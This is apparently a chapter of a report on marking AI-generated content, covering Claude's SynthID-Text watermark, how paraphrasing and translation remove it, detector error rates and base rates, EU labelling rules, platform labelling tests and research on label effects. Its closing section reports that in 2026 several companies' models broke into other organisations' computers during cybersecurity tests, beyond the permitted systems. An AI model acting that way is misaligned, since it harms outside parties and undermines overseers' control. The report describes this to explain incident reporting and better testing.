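Nemecek and colleagues used a more sensitive design. For each of 500 questions, they generated one answer with the watermark, one without it, and another without it from a different random starting point. The third answer showed how much the text would vary anyway. They measured how predictable each answer was to another model, and the watermark changed this by 0.3% on both models. On Llama, changing the random starting point shifted it by 1.5%. An AI judge preferred the watermarked and unwatermarked versions about equally often.

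The results for code were mixed. On Gemma, 61.4% of programs passed their tests without the watermark and 61.8% passed with it. On Llama, the watermark lowered the pass rate from 63.8% to 60.7%, a statistically significant drop. SynthID-Text's guarantee holds on average over all possible keys, so a single key could by chance favour slightly worse programs. Repeating the test with other keys would show whether that happened here. A company that generates thousands of programs a day would notice a three-point loss.

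Some writers object to watermarking on principle. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* argues that AI companies treat words as interchangeable and cannot judge the quality of writing. "Grey" and "overcast" do differ in sound and association, and a poet might care a great deal which one appears. But without the watermark, the model would still have used a random number to choose between them, so the criticism applies to how language models write in general, and the watermark adds little to the problem. The criticism would have more force against a green list with a strong boost, which pushes the model towards words it ranks lower.

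### What editing does to the mark

Light editing usually leaves some of the watermark in place. According to the research that Nemecek and colleagues reviewed, paraphrasing the text with a second model weakens the watermark greatly, and translation removes it. A student can paraphrase text with a free tool. The proof that attackers can remove any watermark under certain assumptions applies to text as well as pictures.

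The watermark records which model chose the words, regardless of who had the ideas. If a person writes a speech in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the English version carries the mark throughout, because Claude chose every word. If Claude only corrects the speech's commas, it may change too little for the watermark to be detected. Rewriting a Claude text with Gemini would weaken Anthropic's mark and add Google's.

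Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that when press officers use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts, the resulting text could carry an AI signature. This is a real possibility for translations and heavy rewrites, but unlikely for a simple spelling check.

### The launch in Claude

Google used a text watermark for two years with little public attention, but Anthropic attracted a great deal in August 2026 when it announced that Claude models launched from 2 August would watermark all the text they generate worldwide. It had no lasting way to limit the watermark to the EU, and users could not switch it off. On 14 August it said it was using a version of SynthID-Text.

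Since then Anthropic has extended the watermark to many older models. By early December, *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including ones that customers reach through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes certain sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's choices are. At a very low temperature the model nearly always picks its most likely token, so the watermark has almost no influence on which token it picks.

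Many users objected angrily that the watermark would damage Claude's code, that it might secretly identify them, that it was useless because anyone could remove it, and that nobody could escape it. The last two objections contradict each other. A tool on the software site GitHub meant to remove the mark received more than 10,000 stars (users' bookmarks) within a week, although its maker had published no evidence that it worked.

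The number of people who left is harder to establish. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that dozens of users had announced cancellations on X and that reporters had spoken to four of them. Anthropic said it had seen no broader trend. Dozens of posts are weak evidence of a commercial problem for a company with as many customers as Anthropic, though people may leave without announcing it.

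### Why OpenAI held back in 2024

OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the company thought people could remove the mark too easily. It also worried about text being wrongly flagged at large scale, and about the effect on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for help with their writing.

Later tests support the concern that watermarks can be removed, although many people copy a chatbot's answer unchanged. Commercial incentives may also have played a part, because users who want to hide their use of AI can switch to a rival that adds no mark. OpenAI has since signed the EU marking code, which commits it to watermarking longer texts.

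Suspicion that ChatGPT's text contains hidden marks predates the law. In 2025, users found invisible characters in its output, which OpenAI said were a by-product of training. SynthID-Text adds no such characters, so a program that strips them out does not remove its watermark.

### Which claims can outsiders check?

Anthropic and its critics each made claims that the other could not test. Nemecek and colleagues sorted these claims by the evidence needed to settle them. Much of the evidence so far comes from the published method, which Anthropic may have configured differently in its own version.

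| Claim | Can outsiders check it? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | Yes, by inspecting Claude's output and bills | Inspections support Anthropic |
| It makes the output worse | On open-weight models, yes; on Claude, only if Anthropic provides answers with and without it | No measurable loss in prose; a small loss in code on one of two models |
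| It is easy to remove, or impossible to remove | On open-weight models, yes; on Claude, only with access to its detector | It largely survives light edits, but not a full rewrite |
| It flags people's own writing after Claude has edited it | Only with access to the detector | Anthropic accepts that this can happen; nobody has published a rate |
| Anthropic switches it off for predictable text | No, unless Anthropic publishes its settings | Anthropic says it does not apply the mark where only one answer is right, but gives no cut-off |
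| It identifies the user | No, this would take an independent audit | The published method contains no information about users |

Whether the watermark can be used to identify users is the hardest question to settle. Anthropic states that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that could identify a person, an organisation or a chat. But a company could trace text without hiding a name in it. If it gave each of 1,000 business customers a different key, it could test a leaked document against every key to see which one matched. From outside, this would look the same as using a single shared key. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but an auditor would have to inspect how it creates and assigns keys to rule it out.

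Other claims would be much easier to test. Anthropic could generate answers to the same questions with the watermark on and off, and publish both sets. It could also disclose whether it uses a cut-off for predictable text and how much of its output falls below it. Nemecek and colleagues argue that such disclosure would not help attackers, because paraphrasing works without knowledge of the settings. That seems right for removing the watermark, but a full description might help someone forge it.

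Anthropic has since opened its detector to selected organisations, including independent researchers, journalists and regulators. They can now measure how well the watermark in Claude's own text survives editing, provided the detector gives them enough detail. A score would show the evidence weakening as they changed more words, whereas a yes or no would show only when the detector stopped finding the watermark.

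## Using a detector and interpreting its answer

A teacher who suspects that AI wrote an essay can try two kinds of "AI detector". A watermark detector looks for one provider's mark, using that provider's secret key. A style classifier, which uses no key, compares the essay with patterns in human and machine writing and estimates which it resembles more.

### Style classifiers

A teacher can run a classifier on any text without help from an AI company, but how well it works depends on how much machine writing differs from human writing. Nemecek and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew its classifier in 2023, citing low accuracy. Students can also evade such tools by paraphrasing the text or asking the chatbot to write in another style.

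People writing in a second language are also more likely to be falsely accused of using AI, because classifiers tend to flag text that a language model can easily predict. These writers often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their sentences more predictable.

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that every detector has an upper limit, which Delbianco and colleagues give as

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2.

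AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The total variation distance between the two kinds of writing, *d*, is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. No detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.595 at *d* = 0.1, 0.875 at *d* = 0.5 or 0.995 at *d* = 0.9.

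As models get better at imitating people, *d* shrinks, and a better classifier cannot make up for that. A watermark increases *d* by using a secret key to influence the choice of words, which human writers don't do, but editing reduces *d* again. The bound still allows reliable detection when *d* is large, as it may be for a long, unedited text.

### What a found mark shows

| Answer | What it supports | What it leaves open |
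|---|---|---|
| Mark found | The provider's model probably produced or processed some of the item | Who had the ideas, who wrote the first draft, who changed it later and who endorses it |
| No mark found | The detector found no sign of this provider's mark | Whether a person made the item, and whether another company's model did |

People often use Claude to proofread, translate or summarise their own work, so Anthropic describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive". A school that allows students to translate their drafts with AI can't treat the mark as proof of cheating. It would need other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation in which the student explains the argument.

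The same caution applies to pictures. Google puts its SynthID watermark on edited photographs as well as generated images, so Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, overstates what the watermark shows by writing that it "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. If someone photographs a flood and uses an AI tool to remove a rubbish bin from the foreground, a journalist may find a watermark on a picture of a real event.

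A missing mark is even weaker evidence. A Claude text may lack a detectable mark because it is short, because somebody paraphrased it, or because it came from a model that did not yet add marks. Claude's detector also can't find Gemini's watermark. So an official who finds no mark in a letter learns very little about whether a person wrote it.

### How often is a flag right?

How far a flag can be trusted depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all tested texts that carry the mark. The table shows the results for 10,000 texts, using a hypothetical detector that finds 90% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones.

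| Texts that carry the mark | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 99 | 48% |

In the second case, most of the flagged writers did not submit a marked text, although the detector is exactly as good as in the first. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is

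*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Raising the detection rate would barely help. With a base rate of 1%, only 50% of flags would be right even if the detector found every marked text. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 90%. For short texts, the detection rate may be much lower than 90%. At the 39% that Nemecek and colleagues measured on 200-token answers, only 28% of flags would be right with the original false-positive rate.

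The base rate here is the share of texts that carry this provider's mark, not the share written with any AI. A teacher seldom knows that share, but can use other evidence to estimate the chance that a particular essay carries the mark. If invented references put that chance at 50%, a flag raises it to about 99%. Detectors are therefore much better for following up a suspicion than for screening a whole school.

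Screening many essays also makes a false flag more likely. If 30 students each submit one unmarked essay and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is about 26%, rising to about 95% over ten assignments. Rerunning the same detector on an essay does not help, since it will normally return the same score.

### Supported, not supported or inconclusive

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the score was to the threshold. Google's published text detector therefore has a third answer, "uncertain". Delbianco and colleagues propose a version with a separate limit for each kind of mistake: 1% for finding a watermark in a text that has none, and 10% for ruling out a watermark that is present. The first limit is stricter because a false accusation does more damage.

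The provider first collects texts that it knows to be marked or unmarked. Say it has 499 of each. The detector scores the suspect essay and makes two comparisons:

1. It counts the unmarked texts that score at least as high as the essay, adds one and divides by 500. If the result is 1% or less, it rules out "unmarked".
2. It counts the marked texts that score no higher than the essay, adds one and divides by 500. If the result is 10% or less, it rules out "marked".

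If two unmarked texts score at least as high as the essay and 150 marked texts score at least as low, the results are 0.6% for "unmarked" and about 30% for "marked". The detector rules out only "unmarked" and reports that the evidence supports a watermark. With 25 unmarked and 80 marked texts, the results are 5.2% and 16.2%, so the detector can rule out neither and reports "inconclusive". If it rules out only "marked", it reports "not supported". If it rules out both, something unusual has happened, such as an attack or a change of model version, and it reports "inconclusive" with a warning.

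As marked text is edited more heavily, this method produces inconclusive answers before it produces false accusations. In a simulation with marked texts of 1,600 tokens, the share of "supported" answers fell from 88% with no editing to 3% when 40% of the tokens had been replaced, and nearly all the other answers became inconclusive.

That works only if the provider's comparison texts resemble the suspect one. When Delbianco and colleagues compared edited texts with unedited ones, the detector wrongly returned "not supported" for 80% to 99.8% of marked texts, instead of about 10%. A teacher should therefore ask what kinds of text and editing the provider used to set up the detector. A 1% error limit also doesn't mean a 99% chance that AI wrote the essay, because that chance still depends on the base rate.

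### Which detectors can the public use?

As of early December 2026, anyone can check pictures and recordings from several large companies, but not whether a text carries Claude's watermark.

| Tool | What it checks | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID watermarks in images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao | Everyone, since 7 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's checker | Signed metadata and SynthID watermarks in images and audio made with its own tools | Everyone |
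| Anthropic's file checker | Claude's signed metadata in files | Everyone |
| Anthropic's text detector | Claude's text watermark | Approved organisations |

When Google opened its detector, it also announced that support for Apple's marks would follow. OpenAI also offers its checker as a programming interface, so a newsroom could build it into its own software. According to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, the checker runs in the browser and the file never leaves the user's device. This is useful for a journalist with a confidential document, but the tool reads only the record attached to the file, so it will find nothing in a screenshot.

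Journalists should therefore ask the sender for the original file before testing anything. If they have only a screenshot, they can still look for a watermark.

Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, explains that the laboratories tightly control their text detectors and the keys to them. Anyone can download Google's SynthID-Text software, but it can't find a company's marks without the key that company uses in its own service.

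### The EU code's rules for detectors

Signatories of the EU marking code must offer a free detector for every kind of mark they use. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a fair fee to someone who makes a very large number of requests, if the detector is expensive to run. The Canadian company from earlier sections has three million users, so it can't charge this fee. Regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access.

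Companies must let the public use the detector if the public may see the content. For plain text, however, they may limit access to verified experts until more reliable methods become standard. They may do the same with style classifiers, which the code treats as optional.

The European Commission's code also requires a detector's answer to be easy to understand and, where feasible, to show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can ask for a signed copy of the answer with the time, the name of the detector and a hash of the item. The hash lets a student or a court confirm which version somebody tested. The company must delete the submitted item immediately after checking it. If the company replaces a detector, the new one must still recognise old marks.

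The code doesn't require the signed copy to include the score or the detector's error rates. Delbianco and colleagues would add both, along with the detector's version and a note on whether it was calibrated for that kind of text. Without those details, a student could prove which essay the university tested but couldn't judge how reliable the result was.

Checking several companies' marks is still slow. CEPIC, a picture industry association, points out that fact-checkers must upload an image to each provider's system by hand. The code's deadline of 2 February 2027 for making watermark detectors work together leaves signatories four options, of which they must adopt at least one:

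- a standard interface that sends a request to the right detector
- a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector that any signatory can join
- another method that works comparably well.

An earlier draft would have made a publicly readable watermark mandatory for images, audio and video, but it is now only one of the options, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The choice affects accuracy as well as convenience. If a shared service ran 20 detectors on every item, each with an independent false-positive rate of 1%, about 18% of unmarked items would match at least one. A signal that points to a single detector would avoid most of those errors. Without one, the service would need much stricter thresholds.

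### Unequal errors

A watermark detector looks for a key rather than a style, so it avoids the classifiers' particular bias against predictable writing. But non-native speakers can still be at a disadvantage. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which native and non-native English writers used AI under the same rules, which allowed only limited help such as grammar correction. The non-native writers' essays had stronger watermarks because the AI changed more of their words.

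In these cases the detector may be right about the mark, but a teacher is wrong to treat the mark as proof of misconduct. A university could set a different threshold for each group, but it would have to classify students by language background, which raises privacy concerns. It would be simpler not to punish anyone because of a mark alone.

Detection may also vary between languages. Many models split words in Chinese or Arabic into more tokens than the equivalent English words, so the same content can give the detector a different amount of evidence. In an audio benchmark covering 25 languages, some methods had unusual rates of missed marks in Georgian and Esperanto. Under some conditions, detectors also accepted forged marks on women's speech more often than on men's.

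Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues know of no comparable published study of image watermarks. Of the seven major benchmarks they reviewed, only the audio one reported results by language or group. The AI Act does not require such figures, and the EU code calls for tests on "diverse" content without specifying languages or groups of people. A journalist in Tbilisi therefore has good reason to ask a company for its error rate in Georgian.

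### Forged and misleading marks

Attackers can cause a separate kind of error by forging a provider's mark on items its model never made. Published false-positive rates don't show how often such forgeries would succeed, because they normally cover only unmarked items.

Someone can also discredit a genuine photograph without forging anything, by lightly editing it with an AI tool. The new copy may then carry a valid watermark. A detector that reports this watermark is correct, but its result makes it easier to call the whole scene fake. A journalist should look for earlier copies, ask who took the picture and compare it with other photographs of the event.

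Two marks on the same item can also disagree, for example when someone opens a Word document written by Claude, replaces most of the text and keeps the old metadata. Ordinary editing may have caused the disagreement, so it is a reason to investigate the file's history rather than evidence of forgery.

### Should everyone have access?

The strongest reason to open detectors to the public is that people accused of using AI could then check the claim themselves. Anthropic's text detector is available to educational organisations, so a university may be able to test an essay when the student who wrote it can't. Nemecek and colleagues add that the company that built the detector also sets its thresholds and settles disputes about its results.

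One reason to restrict access to detectors is security, since a public detector helps people who want to remove or forge marks. This reason is weaker for text, because thorough paraphrasing usually removes the mark without a detector. The code gives a better reason for text, which is that results on short or edited texts can mislead people who don't know how to interpret them.

Delbianco and colleagues point out that restricting public access also gives companies a poor incentive. A company can justify the restriction more easily the less reliable its text detector is, and it decides how much to spend on improving the detector.

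Anyone can check some experimental watermarks with a public key, but only the holder of a separate secret key can create them. This would make forgery harder while keeping the detector public, though an attacker could still use the detector to check whether a removal attempt had worked. Until such methods are ready for ordinary text, a university that uses a restricted detector should at least give the student the signed result and let an independent expert repeat the test.

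## Labelling content for viewers

A label can reach everyone who sees the content, including people who would not think to use a detector. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 require a notice that people can see or hear without a special tool, so a publisher in the EU cannot meet its labelling duty with a watermark or signed metadata.

Before publishing, the publisher has to decide whether the content needs a label, what the label should say, where to put it and when viewers must see it.

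### What needs a label in the EU

A publisher can make a deepfake without meaning to fool anyone. The test is whether the content would mislead the audience the publisher can reasonably expect. If that audience includes children or elderly people, content that would mislead just those groups may meet the test.

The European Commission's examples of deepfakes include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff, even though the message is harmless, and an advertisement in which AI makes a product look better than it really is. The Commission doesn't count a video of mice arguing about cheese as a deepfake, and it normally doesn't count a real car shown in front of an AI-generated landscape, because the landscape doesn't mislead buyers about the car.

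The rule for text applies when a publisher wants to inform the public about subjects such as politics, health or consumer safety. It covers a weather service's AI-written storm warning and the AI-edited parts of a listed company's reports to investors. It does not cover fantasy novels, ordinary product descriptions or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

The exception for edited text applies only if the reviewer knows the subject and at least checks the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. It also stops applying if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The EU marking code does not require publishers to record each review, so an authority may struggle to prove that an editor only skimmed an article.

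For deepfakes in evidently artistic or satirical works, the European Commission's code allows the lighter disclosure to appear in the opening credits, in the description beside a video or on a cinema ticket. If a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary rule applies.

The Digital Services Act lists prominent markings among the measures very large platforms can take against systemic risks. That provision also covers deceptive pictures made without AI. A deployer can use a platform's labelling tool if the tool produces a clear enough notice, but the deployer remains responsible for the result.

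### Wording, position and timing

Under the code, a visual label must have the letters "AI" as its main element. Publishers can design their own label or use a free EU icon. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* describes the icon's three versions: one for fully generated content, one for partly modified content, and a basic one for publishers that want to add their own text or a link to more details.

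The Commission tested the designs on users in several member states. People noticed all of them, but those with a word such as "modified" did better and made it clearer what AI had done. The code doesn't give the number of participants or the scores, so outsiders can't tell from the code how large the advantage was. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, has since published a set of icons in Slovenian. It points out that labelling is mandatory, although using these icons is voluntary.

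The position depends on the medium:

| Content | Where the label goes | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Image | On the image, clear of other elements, for example in the top right corner | Whenever someone sees the image |
| Video | On the picture | At the start, after advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals |
| Audio | A spoken notice, plus a visual label if there is a screen | At the start, with reminders in long or live recordings where appropriate |
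| Text | At the top or near the headline | When the reader first encounters the text |

Each viewer must get the notice by the time they are first exposed to the content. The code therefore calls for repeating the notice in videos, since someone who joins a live stream halfway through will have missed one shown at the start. A sentence in the terms of use does not count, because hardly anyone reads them.

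The code also requires the label to be embedded in the content unless an equivalent is available, such as an overlay on the player. An embedded label is more likely to survive a screenshot, whereas an overlay disappears when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere.

### Labels in China and India

In China, the wording of a platform's notice depends on the evidence. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the notice says so. If only the uploader has declared it, the notice says the content may be AI-generated. If the platform finds signs of AI without either of these, the notice says the content is suspected to be AI-generated. This gives viewers some idea of how certain the platform is, which the EU icon doesn't, although many may not notice the difference between "may be" and "suspected".

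India requires a prominent label on realistic synthetic images and video, and a notice at the start of synthetic audio. The largest social networks must label a post if the uploader declares it synthetic or the network's own checks indicate that it is. An earlier draft required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture, but the final rule sets no size.

### Applying the rules to three cases

| Case | EU | China | India |
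|---|---|---|---|
| Satirical video of a real politician | Label, with a flexible position | Visible label | Prominent label if the video looks real |
| AI-written news summary checked by an editor | No label if the review was substantial | Visible label, with no exception for editors | Outside the rule, which excludes standalone text |
| Retouched photograph | No label for minor changes | Label if AI significantly changed the content | No label for routine editing in good faith |

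Suppose a comedy programme uses AI to show a real transport minister selling trains at a flea market. The humour and the criticism are obvious, so the programme can put an EU icon beside the video player. Putting the icon in the picture would be safer, because somebody may repost a clip without the surrounding page. If the minister instead announced the sale in a realistic speech, viewers might miss the joke, and the ordinary rule would apply.

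In the second case, a newspaper uses AI to summarise its reporter's article about a council decision. If the editor compares the summary with the article and corrects any mistakes, the summary does not need a label. If software then rewrites the approved summary for the phone app, the newspaper must either label the new version or have somebody review it.

The photograph is the hardest case. Brightening a picture of a demonstration or reducing the noise in it would not make it a deepfake. The European Commission also gives removing a passer-by as an example of a minor edit, so removing one from the edge of the picture would probably need no label. But the Commission warns that substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may affect how far readers can trust it. Removing a line of police officers would need a label, because it would give readers a false idea of what happened.

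### Do platforms show labels?

The best evidence on platform labelling comes from journalists who posted AI-generated content and checked whether a label appeared. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran the largest test in 2025 and repeated it in 2026. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a smaller test with one video from OpenAI's Sora.

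| Test | Posts | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts with images or videos | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 labelled (33%) |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on each platform | Eight | One platform disclosed it |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | The same five as in October | Between 14% and 67% labelled, depending on the platform |

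YouTube was the only one of the eight platforms in The Washington Post's test to label the video. It used the words "Altered or synthetic content", but only in a description that viewers had to open. This would be a poor label under the EU code, because it requires a click and doesn't mention AI. All eight platforms also removed the video's signed metadata.

In Indicator's first test, the best platform, Pinterest, labelled only 55% of the AI content. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, which is harder to excuse because each company controlled both the generator and the platform.

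By March 2026 LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. Indicator found that whether a post was labelled depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload. IPTC adds that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Labelling therefore works when the generator adds a mark that the platform reads and displays. Meta did not seem to be adding signed metadata to content from its meta.ai site, although it helps lead the group that sets the standard.

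These tests used content from well-known companies that had promised to mark it, so the results may be better than for AI content in general. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, instead examined posts that appeared in search results in 2025. TikTok had labelled about half of those with AI imagery. Instagram had labelled 23%, but that was three of only 13 posts.

Both Indicator tests took place before Article 50 applied, and neither included a platform in mainland China. They provide a baseline for measuring the effect of the EU's rules, but they are not evidence that either the European or the Chinese rules work. A repeat in the EU would have to count labels added by deployers separately from those added by platforms. Otherwise, a platform could be credited or blamed for a publisher's labelling.

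### Persuasion by labelled messages

Even a label that appears as intended may not change what people think. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

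The messages increased support for the policies by 9.74 points on average on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label could therefore have reduced persuasion by about 1.7 points at most, less than a fifth of the messages' effect. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so the result was not due to people missing or doubting the label.

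This result may not apply to every political message. The researchers chose subjects on which few people had strong opinions, and the messages used evidence and logical arguments, which may persuade readers whoever wrote them. The label also described the model as an expert, which a plain "AI" icon does not do. Older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. Still, if a campaign used AI to write a well-argued leaflet, a label would probably not make it much less persuasive.

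### Belief in true and false claims

Labels have more effect on how accurate people think content is. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this on a representative sample of British adults. Half saw an article labelled as AI-generated and half saw it unlabelled. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. Earlier results were mixed, perhaps because many studies relied on volunteers from online panels.

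Labels also reduce belief in true information. Altay and Gilardi found that people trusted headlines less when a label attributed them to AI, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) explains that readers assumed AI had done all the work. A newspaper that used AI only to shorten a reporter's headline could therefore lose readers' trust by giving it a plain "AI-generated" label.

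Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested images in a survey of 1,354 people. Participants judged news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made pictures. The labels had three effects:

- People believed false claims less when the AI picture beside them had a label.
- They also believed true claims less when the AI picture beside them had a label.
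- They became more likely to believe false claims next to human-made pictures, which had no label.

The third effect matters because it is easy to mislead people with old photographs. Someone can post a real picture of a flood from ten years ago and say the flood happened yesterday. No AI label would appear, and viewers used to seeing labels might take that as a sign that the post is true.

The first effect is what lawmakers hope for, but the other two suggest that people used the label as a shortcut instead of examining the claim. The study's 18 focus-group participants had expected labels to help people recognise AI images and avoid deception. They were right about the AI images, but labels did not protect people against deception in general.

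### Unlabelled content

Research on fact-checking warnings has found a similar effect, known as the implied truth effect. When only some false stories have a warning, people trust the rest more because they assume someone has checked them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

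Incomplete labelling makes this more serious. Suppose half the pictures in a feed are AI-generated (an invented share) and the platform labels a third of those, roughly as in the first Indicator test. Of every 100 pictures, about 17 would be labelled and 83 would not. A viewer who assumed that the unlabelled pictures were photographs would be wrong about roughly 33 of the 83, or 40%.

A partly labelled feed can also make people suspicious. In another experiment in the same paper, participants read Airbnb hosts' profiles that people had written. Telling them that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Viewers who see labels on some of the content in a feed know that they are looking at such a mixture.

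### Deepfakes after a warning

A video can influence people even if they know it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people watched a fictional official admit to taking a bribe. In the third, they watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read only that deepfakes exist.

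The table shows the share of participants in the last two experiments who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real recording | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

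In the bribe experiment, 10.4% of a comparison group reached the same conclusion after watching a version in which noise covered the confession. The deepfake without a warning therefore raised that share by about 76 percentage points, and the specific warning removed about half of that increase. Each group had only 34 to 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Disbelief in the warning does not fully explain the result, because across the three experiments, between 45% and 54% of the people who had seen a warning and accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the video as part of a story, as they would a confession in a film, because the official and his crime were fictional. With a real politician, viewers would also have other evidence to consider.

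The warnings also made people doubt genuine recordings, though the specific warning's effect on the meat-eating confession was small and not statistically significant. The general warning did not persuade people that the bribe video was fake, but it still made them less willing to find the official guilty. A platform that displayed "beware of deepfakes" above every video could help a guilty politician dismiss a real recording.

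In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a larger sample. In their first experiment, 1,250 people in Britain read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness accused a politician of being the driver. A warning made viewers less likely to blame the politician, but they still blamed him more than people who had seen no video did.

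The warning in the experiment was that the content was "likely to be false", which is a much stronger message than an EU icon. An icon with only the words "AI generated" would probably have less effect, though the experiment did not test one. In a real case, removing an unlawful deepfake or limiting its spread would protect the politician better than a label, because fewer people would see the accusation.

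### Informing, reducing belief and deterring makers

*Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) argues that a label's design should depend on its purpose. Lawmakers often combine several purposes, but the evidence for each is different.

Labels are best at informing people that AI was involved, provided that people see them. Nearly everyone in the persuasion experiment accepted the AI label. Results were weaker for video. After a specific warning, 60% to 82% of viewers believed that a deepfake was fake. Fewer than half of those viewers gave the warning as a reason, and more mentioned flaws in the video itself. Some viewers may become harder to convince as fakes improve and lose these flaws.

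A plain "AI-generated" label also doesn't show how much AI did. Helberger and colleagues recommend saying whether AI generated or edited the content and what human checks took place. But AlgoSoc, the research programme that published their work, warns that too much detail can lead people to ignore a notice. The EU's "generated" and "modified" icons are a sensible compromise because one extra word corrects the most common misunderstanding.

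AI labels are an imprecise way to reduce belief in false content. They lower belief in some fakes, but also in true claims, and may raise belief in unlabelled falsehoods. A label that warns of possible harm suits this purpose better. *Unspectacular Feed* describes research by Wittenberg and colleagues in which both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label about AI origin alone did little to discourage engagement. Labels warning that the content might mislead were better suited to discouraging people from sharing it. However, someone must first judge whether the post is misleading, which takes longer than reading a watermark and invites disputes.

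The evidence that labels deter deceptive makers is weakest, because none of these experiments measured whether people post fewer fakes when the law requires labels. A fraudster has no reason to add one. Labels do reduce trust in honest users. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use had this effect, even when people already suspected it. A novelist might respond by using less AI or by keeping quiet about it.

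### The right to know

Labels can be worth having even if they do not change beliefs. When the code appeared, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that "Europeans have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the code, labels are meant to inform people about the origin of content, not whether it is trustworthy.

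This argument holds even if AI content is no worse than human content. A reader may agree with every word of an AI-written article and still prefer to spend her time and money on human journalists. Someone watching an appeal for donations may want to know whether the child in it exists, even if the charity and the need are real. Similarly, country-of-origin labels on food let shoppers act on their own preferences, including ones the government doesn't share.

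On this view, Gallegos and colleagues' result does not show that the labels failed, because most participants understood who had supposedly written the message and were free to find it convincing. The results on true headlines are more troubling. If a label leads readers to think that AI wrote an article when it only corrected the grammar, it misleads them about the article's origin. A right to know therefore supports accurate labels but gives little reason to put the same label on every use of AI.

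Viewers also have a reason to complain about the platforms' record, regardless of how labels affect beliefs, because a person who wants to avoid synthetic videos can't do so on a platform that labels only a third of them. Helberger and colleagues suggest letting users filter out AI content or give it lower priority. This setting would make labels more useful to people who care about origin, without making everyone else more suspicious of true stories. It would also make missing labels more noticeable, because every unlabelled AI video would get through the filter.

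## Reporting serious incidents

Developers and governments also need to find out what the tests missed. In 2026 several companies discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic, one of these companies, concluded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It has since added a test based on what went wrong, a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted systems.

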